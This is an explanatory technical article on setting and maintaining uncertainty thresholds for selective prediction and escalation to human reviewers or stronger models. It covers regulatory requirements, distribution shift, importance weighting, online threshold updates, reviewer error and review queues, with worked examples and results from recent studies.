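As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Act sets no general figure for acceptable accuracy or risk. A developer may still use a quantile threshold, but the required accuracy must be reported separately because the percentile does not measure it.

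The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a medical device's probable benefits against its probable risks. Its regulation for software that diagnoses retinal disease requires sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, with confidence intervals. The negative predictive value is the share of negative results that are correct, so it would reveal a problem like the one in the Danish X-ray data. The regulation also bars developers from treating several images of one patient as independent without justification.

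The regulation sets no minimum values, so developers propose targets for each device. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor. Its targets were a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 82.5%, and in the trial it reached about 87% and 90%.

In the United Kingdom, software cannot report chest X-rays alone, however strict its threshold, because radiation rules require a human to sign off each report. Nash and colleagues note that a product from the company Oxipit already has European certification to report normal images autonomously. They suggest that, if British law changes, radiologists should regularly read a random sample of the images that software has reported as normal.

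## What happens to each threshold when the data change?

The guarantees described so far assume that validation and future cases are exchangeable. A new hospital, an ageing sensor or a change of season can break that assumption. The resulting difference between validation and future cases is called distribution shift.

A threshold works the same way however the user chose it, but users rely on different things depending on how they chose it. With a tolerance-based threshold, the user relies on a low error rate, which can't be measured without labels. Users of a quantile threshold rely on a fixed withholding rate, which they can check without labels by counting how many predictions are withheld.

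Here are two ways the example of 1,000 cases could change. In the first, hard cases become more common. Every band above the 800th case doubles in size, the lowest band shrinks from 500 cases to 300, and the error rate within each band stays the same. In the second, the scores stay the same but errors among accepted cases double, perhaps because a supplier has changed a material in a way that the model's inputs don't record.

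| Threshold | Measure | Validation data | More hard cases | More errors, same scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 95th percentile | Cases withheld | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| 95th percentile | Accepted-error rate | 2.6% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| Lowest 900 cases, for a 2% target | Cases withheld | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Lowest 900 cases, for a 2% target | Accepted-error rate | 1.8% | 2.9% | 3.6% |

When hard cases become more common, both thresholds withhold twice as many cases. A user would notice the increase, but for the tolerance-based threshold only if somebody had recorded its withholding rate on the validation data. The error rate among accepted cases rises despite the extra withholding. When the errors change but the uncertainty scores don't, the withholding rates stay the same, and there is no visible sign that the 2% target has been missed.

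### A direct test of the 95th percentile

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) tested a quantile threshold on 12 sets of small images. Their networks predicted a number from each image, such as the count of cells in a microscope image, and gave a 90% interval with each prediction. The researchers calibrated these intervals on validation data, then withheld every prediction whose uncertainty score exceeded the 95th percentile of the validation scores.

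They compared several scores, including the network's predicted variance and a density score, which is high when few training images lie near the new image in the network's internal representation. The table gives averages over five networks. Without a shift, the threshold should withhold about 5% of cases, and the intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Data set and what changed | Capture rate, no threshold | Withheld, density score | Capture rate, density score | Withheld, variance | Capture rate, variance |
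|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cells: nothing | 90% | 5% | 91% | 4% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails: counts outside the training range | 54% | 46% | 89% | 31% | 69% |
| Cells-Gap: counts from a gap in the training range | 66% | 51% | 89% | 3% | 65% |
| ChairAngle: nothing | 90% | 3% | 90% | 4% | 90% |
| ChairAngle-Tails: angles outside the training range | 62% | 34% | 90% | 8% | 65% |
| ChairAngle-Gap: angles from a gap in the training range | 69% | 35% | 91% | 2% | 69% |
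| AssetWealth: satellite images of other African countries | 84% | 6% | 85% | 7% | 85% |
| VentricularVolume: hearts before contraction, not after | 73% | 29% | 75% | 31% | 75% |
| BrainTumourPixels: other scans from the same collection | 87% | 3% | 88% | 2% | 88% |
| SkinLesionPixels: Australian images, not Austrian | 80% | 15% | 82% | 22% | 80% |
| HistologyNucleiPixels: tissue from other institutions | 59% | 9% | 60% | 0.1% | 59% |
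| AerialBuildingPixels: rural Austria, not US cities | 70% | 35% | 77% | 29% | 73% |

On the artificial images of cells and chairs, the density score worked as intended. In Cells-Tails, the training images contained between 51 and 150 cells and the test images between 1 and 200, so roughly half of the test images were unfamiliar. The threshold accepted 54% of the test images, and the capture rate rose from about 54% on all test images to 89% on the accepted ones.

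The heart images gave a very different result. The networks were trained on images of hearts at the end of a contraction, when the left ventricle holds little blood, and tested on images of fuller hearts. The density threshold accepted only 71% of cases, so it withheld almost six times as many as intended. Yet the capture rate rose only from 73% to 75%, and withholding the same number of cases at random would have left it at 73%.

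Withholding more cases can even lower the capture rate among the rest. On the aerial images, a score based on the distance to the nearest training examples withheld 16% of cases, and the capture rate fell from 70% to 65%. On the heart images, the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks withheld 31%, and the capture rate fell from 80% to 76%. These averages imply that the ensemble's intervals captured about 87% of the withheld cases, probably because disagreement also widens the intervals, and wide intervals miss less often. A user with an error limit might therefore have gained more from this threshold than the capture rate suggests, but Gustafsson and colleagues did not count errors above a limit.

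The withholding rate is also a poor measure of how much a shift has lowered the capture rate. With predicted variance as the score, the threshold withheld similar shares of the AssetWealth images (7%) and the ChairAngle-Tails images (8%), but the capture rates were 85% and 65%. On the tissue images, it withheld about 0.1% of cases, while 41% of the accepted intervals missed.

Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the density score worked so much better on artificial images. They suggested that real images may need a better model of what the training data look like.

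### Retests from 2025 and 2026

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, testing 95% intervals rather than a percentile threshold. For each data set, it includes a mild shift, in which new cases still overlap with the training data, and a hard one. The hard shifts include concrete older than any specimen in the training data, a new type of engine fault, and winter readings from an air-quality sensor.

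Without a shift, the conformal methods captured at least 94.6% of true values on every data set. Under the hard shifts, the average capture rate of the 11 methods that always give an interval was between 40% and 75%.

The methods failed in different ways, and this affects what a threshold can do:

- Models built from decision trees kept the same interval beyond the training range, however far away the new case was. A threshold on interval width cannot react to that.
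- Gaussian processes, which widen their intervals away from the training data, sometimes captured every true value, but only with intervals twice as wide as the whole range of the target. A rule that accepts narrow intervals would withhold nearly all of these cases.
- Ensembles still ranked their errors correctly but underestimated the size of the errors. A user could keep the score and find a new threshold from new labels, whereas the old threshold would accept too much.

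Careful tuning did not solve the problem. Improvements on validation data predicted improvements under the mild shifts, but their correlation with improvements under the hard shifts was only 0.04.

Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on two datasets. CIFAR-10C adds artificial corruptions of increasing severity to the CIFAR-10 photographs, and Camelyon17 tests whether a model can detect cancer in tissue images from a hospital that was not in its training data. Accuracy on accepted cases fell further below that of an ideal ranking as the corruption became more severe, and the gap also widened on images from the new hospital. They conclude that withholding uncertain cases no longer isolates the easy ones. Lower overall accuracy may explain part of the wider gap, but the user receives more wrong answers either way.

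Even a change of prompt can count as a shift. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* sets a threshold for the language model Qwen3-4B with an ordinary prompt, then applies it when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. The withholding rate rose from 13% to 33%, and the accepted-error rate from 7.3% to 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold set on answers to the new prompt lowered the accepted-error rate to 6.7% but withheld 64% of the questions.

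### Monitoring the withholding rate

The withholding rate is still worth watching, because tracking it takes no extra work and it often changes when the data do. But it is difficult to tell whether a change in the rate reflects a shift in the data or chance.

Suppose that a threshold at the 95th percentile withholds 35 of the latest 400 cases. If its true withholding rate on ordinary cases is 5%, the expected number is 20, and the standard deviation is

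$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4$$

The count is then 3.4 standard deviations too high, but this may be weaker evidence of a shift than it looks, because a threshold set from 1,000 validation cases can easily have a true rate of 6.4%. The expected number would then be 25.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9, and the count would be only about 1.9 standard deviations too high.

The count has a standard deviation of about 5.2, allowing for both the uncertain threshold and the chance variation in the new cases. It is 2.9 standard deviations above 20, and ordinary data would produce a count this high roughly one time in 200. That justifies an investigation, though a team that ran the check every day could expect about two false alarms a year. If successive cases resemble one another, as video frames do, false alarms will be more frequent.

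More validation scores would make the check more sensitive, and they are easy to collect because they need no labels. With 10,000 scores, the true rate is unlikely to exceed 5.4%, and even at that rate, 35 withheld cases would be three standard deviations above the expected number.

The check should also look for counts that are too low. On the tissue images, the variance threshold would usually have withheld none of 400 cases, instead of about 20. Reviewers might welcome the lighter workload, even though the model was failing.

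An alarm shows only that the scores have changed, so someone still has to check whether errors have become more common. In the metal simulations by Fonea and colleagues, the threshold withheld every case from a colder metal, even though the errors there were smaller than before.

### Why a fresh percentile hides the shift

Some systems recalculate the 95th percentile from recent scores, which keeps the reviewers' workload steady. Such a threshold withholds about 5% of cases even when the data change, so the withholding rate can no longer be used to detect a shift.

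A recalculated threshold also accepts more errors. In the example with more hard cases, the original threshold withholds 10% of cases, and 4.6% of the accepted predictions are wrong. Recalculating the threshold returns the withheld share to 5% and raises the error rate among accepted predictions to 6.0%, because about a third of the newly accepted predictions are wrong.

A team with a fixed number of reviewers may have to raise the threshold. It can still count the cases that exceed the original threshold and use that count for monitoring.

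### Giving validation cases different weights

If the new cases differ from the old ones only in how often each kind occurs, the user can correct for this without new labels. Importance weighting gives each validation case x the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{how common such cases are now}}{\text{how common they were in the validation data}}$$

In the example with more hard cases, the weights are 0.6 for the lowest band, 1 for the next band and 2 for the rest. For the threshold that accepts the lowest 900 validation cases, the weighted error rate is

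$$\frac{0.6 \times 2 + 1 \times 6 + 2 \times 8}{0.6 \times 500 + 1 \times 300 + 2 \times 100} = \frac{23.2}{800} = 2.9\%$$

This is the correct rate after the shift, so the user can see that the threshold no longer meets the 2% target and move to a stricter one. Of the example's six thresholds, the loosest that still meets it accepts only 60% of the new cases.

The correction relies on three assumptions. The model must be wrong as often as before on the same inputs. The validation data must contain every kind of case that now occurs. The weights must be accurate, and users normally have to estimate them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In the example where errors double but the scores stay the same, the inputs have not changed, so all the weights are 1 and the weighted error rate stays at 1.8% when the true rate is 3.6%.

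Unequal weights also reduce the amount of usable data. A common formula for the effective number of cases is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

This gives 781 for the 1,000 cases in the example. If a few validation cases carry almost all the weight, the effective number may be below ten.

Lawal and colleagues tested a weighted form of conformal prediction, which treats the new case as one more validation case with an unknown and possibly infinite error. If the new case has more than 5% of the total weight, no finite 95% interval exists, and the method withholds the prediction. With 1,000 validation cases of average weight 1, this happens when the new case's weight exceeds about 53.

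Under the hard shifts, the method withheld 85% of cases on average, and 98% on the five data sets where it had to extrapolate. It withheld so many because there were too few comparable validation cases. Better weights would not have helped, since the method withheld just as many when the researchers gave it the exact ones. On the predictions it did make, its capture rate was generally close to 95%, but only 67% for the concrete data. Withholding nearly everything is a sensible response to cases unlike any in the validation data, provided that someone else can handle them.

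### A separate threshold for each group

When users can name the groups whose shares may change, they can set a threshold for each. If the accepted-error rate is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of them, so users don't have to estimate weights. This works only if the error rates within each group stay the same and the system can tell which group a new case belongs to.

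*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* tested this in July 2026 on school science questions. The validation data contained equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions. In the test data, half of the questions were hard, a third medium and a sixth easy. The table shows how often the error rate on accepted answers exceeded the 10% target.

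| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% |

The single threshold for Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 11% of trials even without any shift, so the change in the mixture accounts for most, but not all, of the 47%. The researchers searched 100 thresholds without correcting for the number of tests, which is a more likely cause of the 11% than the small validation set they blame, because a valid confidence bound already accounts for a small sample.

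The researchers first defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score, which could have made the single threshold look worse than it was. When they used a different model's score instead, the single threshold failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the group thresholds failed in 2% to 7%.

Their full method arranges the groups in a hierarchy and corrects for the number of groups. If a case fails its own group's threshold, the system tries the threshold of the broader group above. In tests without a shift, Qwen3-4B answered 48% of the questions with this method, compared with 85% with a single threshold. The researchers did not test the hierarchy in the shift experiment, where they used plain group thresholds. Moving up to a broader group could weaken the protection, because that group's threshold again depends on its mixture of cases.

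### Labels from recent cases

All these corrections fail if the errors change in a way that the inputs don't reveal. Only new labels can detect that.

Setting a replacement threshold may not take many. The same researchers moved Llama-3.1-8B from a set of difficult exam questions to the school science questions. With a 10% target, the old threshold let it answer 29% of the new questions, and weighting the old labels raised this to 38%. With new labels alone, the share depended on their number:

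| New labels | Questions answered |
|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 56% |
| 250 | 68% |
| 500 | 70% |

Twenty-five labels are too few to certify a 10% error rate with 95% confidence, which takes at least 29 accepted cases without an error. Pooling 500 new labels with the old ones was worse than using the new labels alone, and the model answered only 42% of the questions.

Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, proposed in March 2026 to keep checking the error rate after deployment. Their system draws a random sample from a window of recent cases, obtains the labels and calculates

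$$\text{upper bound} = \text{error rate in the sample} + \text{margin}$$

The margin shrinks as the sample grows, but it is wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds at every check at once. The system can therefore decide how many labels to request as it goes. If the bound is below the limit, the system continues, perhaps with small adjustments. If it is above the limit, the system sends cases to a fallback such as human review, and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version of the model.

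The researchers tested this on three data streams with a 20% limit on the error rate and labels that arrived late. The cost in the last column combines labels, retraining and other measures in units they chose.

| Method | Safety violations, tissue images from several hospitals | Safety violations, pictures in several styles | Safety violations, artificial shifts | Cost, tissue images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
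| Alarms without any action | 46 | 63 | 52 | 3.2 |
| Withholding uncertain predictions only | 14 | 27 | 19 | 9.8 |
| Retraining on a schedule | 9 | 14 | 10 | 41.5 |
| Their system without the upper bound | 7 | 11 | 8 | 18.7 |
| Their full system | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24.6 |

An uncertainty threshold by itself prevented more than half of the violations, but the system needed the labels to prevent nearly all of them.

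The guarantee requires a loss between 0 and 1 and a uniformly random sample. Escalated cases aren't a random sample, because they have the highest scores, so a user also has to get labels for some accepted cases. A 20% limit is also unusually easy to check. At a 2% limit, even a single check needs labels for about 149 random cases with no model errors among them, and a bound that has to hold at every check needs more.

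### Updating the threshold after each review

In *Careful Judge* (October 2026), Zhang, Luo and colleagues use each reviewer's answer both to improve the model and to update the threshold. Their system, CARE, learns where the model and the reviewers disagree and corrects predictions for similar cases. As the corrections improve, fewer cases need review.

This creates its own shift. Each update changes the scores, so an old threshold may no longer suit them, and the labels come from cases that the system selected. CARE therefore sends some cases to reviewers at random and records each case's probability of being chosen. In the simplest version, a case that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten cases. CARE also scores each group of labeled cases with a version of the model that was not trained on that group, so the same labels can be used for both training and calibration.

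On videos of workplace hazards with a 5% limit, CARE sent 21.7% of cases to reviewers, compared with 57.1% for a fixed threshold on the original model's confidence. Across four data sets, it needed 25% to 81% fewer reviews than the alternatives.

CARE's limit applies to wrong decisions as a share of all cases, and reviewed cases count as correct. If 21.7% of cases go to reviewers, a 5% limit allows an error rate of up to 6.4% among the cases that don't. The proof covers yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that reviewers are always right and that all new cases come from one unchanging population. CARE can therefore keep its guarantee while its model changes, but not when a sensor starts to fail.

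Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier online methods, which allow for arbitrary shifts but control only an average over time. A simple rule of that kind adjusts the threshold after every case:

$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \tau + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{missed error})$$

where "missed error" is 1 if the system accepted a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. Here α limits missed errors as a share of all cases. With a limit of 2%, one missed error lowers the threshold by 0.98γ, and it takes 49 cases without one to bring it back. The threshold cannot keep falling, because below the lowest possible score it accepts nothing and can only rise. In the long run, missed errors therefore cannot exceed 2% of all cases, however the data change.

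The rate can still be much higher for a while after a sudden change. The rule also needs the true answer for every accepted case, so it suits forecasts of electricity demand, where the true value arrives the next day, much better than diagnoses that nobody checks.

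## How do the cost and quality of escalation change the threshold?

Most of the calculations so far assume that every escalated case ends in the right answer. But reviewers make mistakes too. If c is the coverage, R the accepted-error rate and h the share of escalated cases that the reviewer gets wrong, the error rate of the whole system is

$$c\,R + (1-c)\,h$$

Suppose that the reviewer in the example of 1,000 cases errs on 3% of the cases they receive, whichever those are:

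| Cases accepted | Missed errors | Reviewer's errors | Total errors |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 500 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| 800 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 900 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 950 | 25 | 1.5 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 44 | 0 | 44 |

A stricter threshold can increase the total number of errors. Tightening it so that the model accepts 500 cases instead of 800 sends the reviewer 300 more cases. The reviewer makes nine errors on those cases, three more than the model made.

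If reviews were free, a case should go to the reviewer only when the reviewer is less likely than the model to get it wrong. When reviews cost something, the reviewer's error rate adds to the cut-off in Chow's rule:

$$\text{accept if } r(x) < \varepsilon + h(x)$$

If a missed error costs £500 and a review costs £50, the cut-off is 10% with a perfect reviewer and 13% with this one. The user should accept 900 cases with either reviewer. If the reviewer errs on 10% of cases, the cut-off rises to 20%, and accepting 950 cases becomes cheaper than accepting 900.

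### When hard cases are hard for everyone

Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for a person. Suppose another reviewer errs on 3% of the 800 lowest-scoring cases, 10% of the next 100, 15% of the next 50, 20% of the next 40 and 30% of the top ten. Accepting 800 cases now gives 36.5 errors in all, accepting 900 gives 34.5 and accepting 950 gives 36. The best of these thresholds moves from 800 accepted cases to 900, and review removes fewer than ten of the 44 errors.

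A manager who tested this reviewer on a random sample would find an error rate of about 5%. Using that average, the manager would accept 800 cases and expect 18.5 errors, about half the real number. The manager therefore has to test the reviewer on cases that the threshold would escalate.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, tests the effect of reviewer accuracy directly, using simulated reviewers. The model alone was right 92.7% of the time. Escalating to a reviewer who was 90% accurate lowered the system's accuracy to 91.3%, while a reviewer who was 95% accurate raised it to 93.6%. Escalation broke even at a reviewer accuracy of 93.05%, which was the model's own accuracy on the escalated cases.

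That is slightly above the model's overall accuracy, so the escalated predictions were no less accurate than the rest. This is probably because the rule takes costs into account and can escalate a case where a miss is unlikely but would be expensive.

When reviewers' error rates vary, a threshold on the model's uncertainty may no longer be the best rule, even if the score ranks the model's risk perfectly. It is better to escalate the cases where the model's risk exceeds the reviewer's by the most. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) calls this approach learning to defer. In one of its experiments, the decision-maker had information that the model lacked, but was unreliable for one group of people and less accurate than the model overall. At every deferral rate, the system was more accurate with a model that had learned to defer than with one that had only learned to reject.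 The model that had learned to defer passed on more cases from the group that the decision-maker judged well.

### A fixed target can require more reviews

If the reviewer is worse, a user who wants the fewest errors should escalate less, but a user with a fixed error target for the whole system may have to escalate more, because each review removes fewer errors.

Suppose the limit is 20 errors per 1,000 cases, including the reviewer's errors. If the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, the user can accept the model's answer in 900 cases and send 100 for review. At 5%, the user can accept only 800, which doubles the number of reviews to 200. At 7%, none of the example's thresholds meets the limit.

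*READY or Not* (September 2026) found the same effect. The researchers tested 16 AI agents on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The researchers chose a confidence threshold using half the cases and checked it on the other half.

The target applies to agent and reviewer together. For a target of 76%, the researchers picked the threshold with the fewest reviews that reached 81% on the first half. The five-point margin allows for the luck in picking the best threshold on a limited sample. To pass, the threshold then needed a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 76% on the second half. Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds passed with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

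No clinician reviewed the escalated cases. The researchers assumed that reviewers resolve 90% of them correctly, then repeated the analysis with other values. The last two columns are for the 76% target.

| Assumed reviewer success | Cases reviewed, average over agents and targets | Cases reviewed, Sonnet 5 | Cases reviewed, GPT-5.4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 76% | 42% | 69% |
| 85% | 65% | 30% | 50% |
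| 90% | 53% | 30% | 39% |
| 95% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| 100% | 39% | 26% | 27% |

Alone, Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, at 72.5% and 72.8%. With perfect reviewers they would also need almost the same amount of review. The weaker the reviewers, the more it matters that Sonnet 5's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones better. (The shares move in steps because agents state only a limited number of different confidence values. One agent used just five, and could meet the target only by sending every case to review.)

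The researchers also calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which each threshold still passes. For the thresholds chosen for reviewers who succeed 90% of the time, this minimum was 68% for Sonnet 5 and 81% for GPT-5.4. A hospital can compare these minimums with its own clinicians' results, but it would need results on escalated cases, which the researchers warn may be harder than average.

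### How people handle the cases they receive

A person and an AI working together do not reliably outperform the better of the two alone. *READY or Not* cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who found that, over 106 studies, combinations of humans and AI did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Those studies cover many ways of working together, so the average is weak evidence about escalation.

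One danger is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment in which clinicians assessed patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Of the model's 135 predictions, 28 came from conditions where it was right only about 10% of the time. It was right about 91% of the time on the other 107. The researchers withheld the 28 unreliable predictions from some clinicians.

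The researchers used the true answers to decide which predictions to withhold, so the clinicians worked with a nearly ideal threshold. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but it increased false negatives. A clinic that fears missed diagnoses more than false alarms should therefore measure the two kinds of reviewer error separately, under the conditions reviewers will work in, including whether they see the model's prediction.

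Escalation can also remove a safeguard. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. An AI system flags likely errors, a reviewer tries to correct them, and cases without a flag may still get an ordinary review. In the simulation, 24 jurisdictions reached their target when reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors among flagged cases, compared with 27 when reviewers corrected all of them. Missed flags did less damage than failed corrections because ordinary review could still find an error that the AI had not flagged, while a flagged case got no second check.

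### A percentile as a workload budget

The number of reviewers is often fixed. A team that can check 50 of every 1,000 cases will usually set the threshold at the 95th percentile. With the 3% reviewer, this leaves 26.5 errors, which the team can calculate only if it has labels for both accepted and reviewed cases. With the same labels, it can calculate that enough staff for another 50 reviews would remove 7.5 errors.

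*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) gives an example from wildlife cameras, which take huge numbers of pictures, many of them empty. The researchers set the deferral rate at 1%, so people would check about 1,000 of 109,000 images a month. They estimated that this would take at most three hours, compared with 302 hours for checking every image. Both figures assume ten seconds per image, although the researchers estimated that an easy image takes one second. At one second per image, checking all of them would take about 30 hours, which is still ten times the three-hour estimate.

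On about 150,000 test images, the model was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of the 1,297 it deferred. These figures imply that it deferred about 550 errors and kept about 3,300. Deferral was well targeted, since over 40% of the deferred predictions were wrong, but it caught only one error in seven.

People had also mislabelled 15,990 of the test images, or nearly 11%, so they were much less accurate than the model overall. Most of their errors were on images that contained animals. The deferral model therefore sent them more empty images than images with animals.

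A better score catches more errors with the same review budget. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) compares rules for choosing which pixels of a medical image a person should check. One rule removed 42.4% of the errors with a budget of 25% of the pixels. Another, which also uses the model's confidence, removed 48.8% while deferring only 10.9% of the pixels. A single threshold for the whole image wasted reviews on pixels that were uncertain but correct.

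The best score can also depend on the review budget. In the environmental study, one method saved the most money when people could review 5% to 10% of cases, Chow's rule was best at 15% to 20%, and a third method was best at 30% to 50%. A team should compare scores at its own review budget.

Hospitals can plot workload against harm. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that use clinical notes to predict outcomes such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. The method adds two terms to the training objective. One raises the uncertainty for patients whose outcome the model tends to get wrong, and the other pulls each prediction towards the death rate among patients with similar notes.

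The researchers then let the model handle the least uncertain patients and counted the deaths it failed to predict per 1,000 patients. For most levels of automation, CURA missed fewer deaths than an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or ordinary training. All of these results have to be judged against a baseline of 8.8 missed deaths per 1,000, which a model would get by predicting survival for everyone, because only 0.88% of the patients died within the seven days.

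CURA's uncertainty score is the entropy of the predicted risk, scaled from 0 to 1, so a threshold on the score sets a pair of cut-offs on the risk itself. A score below 0.1 means a predicted risk below about 1.3% or above 98.7%, and a patient of average risk falls well within the lower range. The plot also omits the deaths that clinicians would have failed to foresee among the patients passed to them, because the study used past records from a single centre and did not measure these.

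### Queues

A team that can review 50 cases a day should not set its threshold to withhold 50 a day on average. Busy days create a backlog, while spare time on quiet days is lost. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random review times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

where ρ is the average number of arrivals divided by capacity. This is nine cases at 90% of capacity and 99 at 99%. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

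Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, model content moderation this way, with escalated posts waiting for a reviewer. They argue against reserving some reviewers just to label posts for training, because a fixed reserve can't adapt when the number of posts fluctuates. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a similar problem with language models and limited experts, where the cost of deferring a case depends on the current state of the system.

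The threshold should therefore rise when the queue is long. In the example where the reviewer has a 3% error rate, a review costs £50 and the cut-off on risk is 13%. If adding a case to a long queue causes £30 worth of delay, the cut-off rises to 19%. The system should then accept the band with an 18% error rate until the queue shortens.

Reviewers also differ from one another. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, estimate the probability that each reviewer will err on each case, then assign all the cases together to minimize the expected cost of errors within the workload limits. They tested this on fraud detection with simulated teams of nine analysts. The method needs only one analyst's decision for each past case, which is what most companies have on record.

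### Escalate or refuse

Some cases are not worth escalating, because the reviewer would probably get them wrong too. A system can then use two thresholds. It accepts predictions with scores up to the lower one, escalates cases between the two, and gives no answer above the upper one.

Suppose the example concerns manufactured parts, and refusing to judge a part means scrapping it at a cost of £175. The reviewer is the one who does worse on hard cases. Escalating costs £50 plus £500 for each error the reviewer makes. The table gives the expected cost per case:

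| Band of cases, by score | Accept | Escalate | Refuse | Cheapest choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 801st to 900th | £40 | £100 | £175 | Accept |
| 901st to 950th | £90 | £125 | £175 | Accept |
| 951st to 990th | £162.50 | £150 | £175 | Escalate |
| Top 10 | £300 | £200 | £175 | Refuse |

The lower threshold should be at the 950th case and the upper one at the 990th. If the reviewer were wrong on only 3% of cases, escalating would cost £65 in every band and the system should never refuse. A second threshold is useful only where the reviewer's accuracy also falls, or where reviewers have no time left.

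### Escalating to a stronger model

The recipient can also be another model, whose errors are easier to measure than a person's. *SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, February 2026) uses this kind of escalation for models that operate a computer. Given a screenshot and an instruction, the model predicts where to click, and the click is correct if it lands inside the right element.

The model answers ten times, and SafeGround groups the clicks into regions of the screen. The uncertainty score is high when the two leading regions are close rivals or when the clicks scatter over many regions. The threshold is the loosest one whose Clopper–Pearson bound meets the target error rate. (Like Dong and Shinnou's algorithm, this searches many thresholds without a correction for multiple tests.) Uncertain cases go to Gemini 3 Pro, a larger model from Google, which was right 53.3% of the time when it handled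 every case. The table shows the accuracy of the combined systems on a difficult set of professional software screens:

| Target error rate for accepted clicks | Holo1.5-7B | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GUI-Actor-2VL-7B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 34% | 58.7% | 53.7% | 55.2% |
| 38% | 57.9% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| 42% | 55.7% | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| 46% | 53.2% | 50.4% | 53.0% |
| 50% | 52.4% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| No escalation | 52.4% | 41.6% | 40.8% |

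With Holo1.5-7B, the combination beat either model alone by more than five percentage points, so the two models must often fail on different screens. But the error target applies only to the clicks that the smaller model makes itself, and at the 34% target the whole system clicked in the wrong place 41% of the time. UI-TARS did best at the 38% target rather than the strictest one. This is consistent with the example of the 3% reviewer, though a difference of one percentage point may be chance.

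Wang, Fan and Wang motivate their work with actions that are hard to undo, such as approving a payment. A target that allows a third of accepted clicks to be wrong is far too loose for such actions. Stricter targets could not be met because some wrong clicks had low uncertainty scores.

### Controlling errors across two models

SafeGround always uses the larger model's answer for an escalated case. The routing version of LEC instead sets a threshold for each model. If the first model's uncertainty is above its threshold, the question goes to the second model, and if the second model's uncertainty is also above its threshold, the system gives no answer.

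Wang, Aniri and colleagues choose the two thresholds together. They apply LEC's single-model condition to all the answers accepted from either model, then choose the pair of thresholds that accepts the most answers while satisfying it.

In their experiments, setting each threshold separately with the same target for both models made the system miss that target, probably because the second model receives only the questions that were difficult for the first. Suppose the second model is confident on 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 30 of those wrong, which meets a 5% target. The first model accepts 400 of the same 600 and gets 20 wrong, which also meets it. If those 400 were the easier ones, they might contain only six of the second model's 30 errors. The second model then answers the other 200 with 24 errors, a rate of 12%, and the system as a whole gets 44 of 600 answers wrong, or 7.3%.

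On CommonsenseQA with a 5% error target, Qwen2.5-3B alone could answer 20.3% of the questions. Adding LLaMA-3.1-8B as the second model raised this to 33.9%, with each model answering about half of those questions. But LLaMA-3.1-8B alone could answer 33.4%, so routing mainly saved calls to the larger model. With Qwen2.5-7B as the first model, routing raised the share only from 50.7% to 51.0%.

The average error rate stayed within the target in these tests. However, the proof for two models repeats the step that fails in the proof for one model, and searching over pairs of thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe pair will look safe by chance. A user who needs a guarantee for a specific system can list a few pairs in advance and test them on labelled cases with a Bonferroni correction, counting the errors of the whole system.
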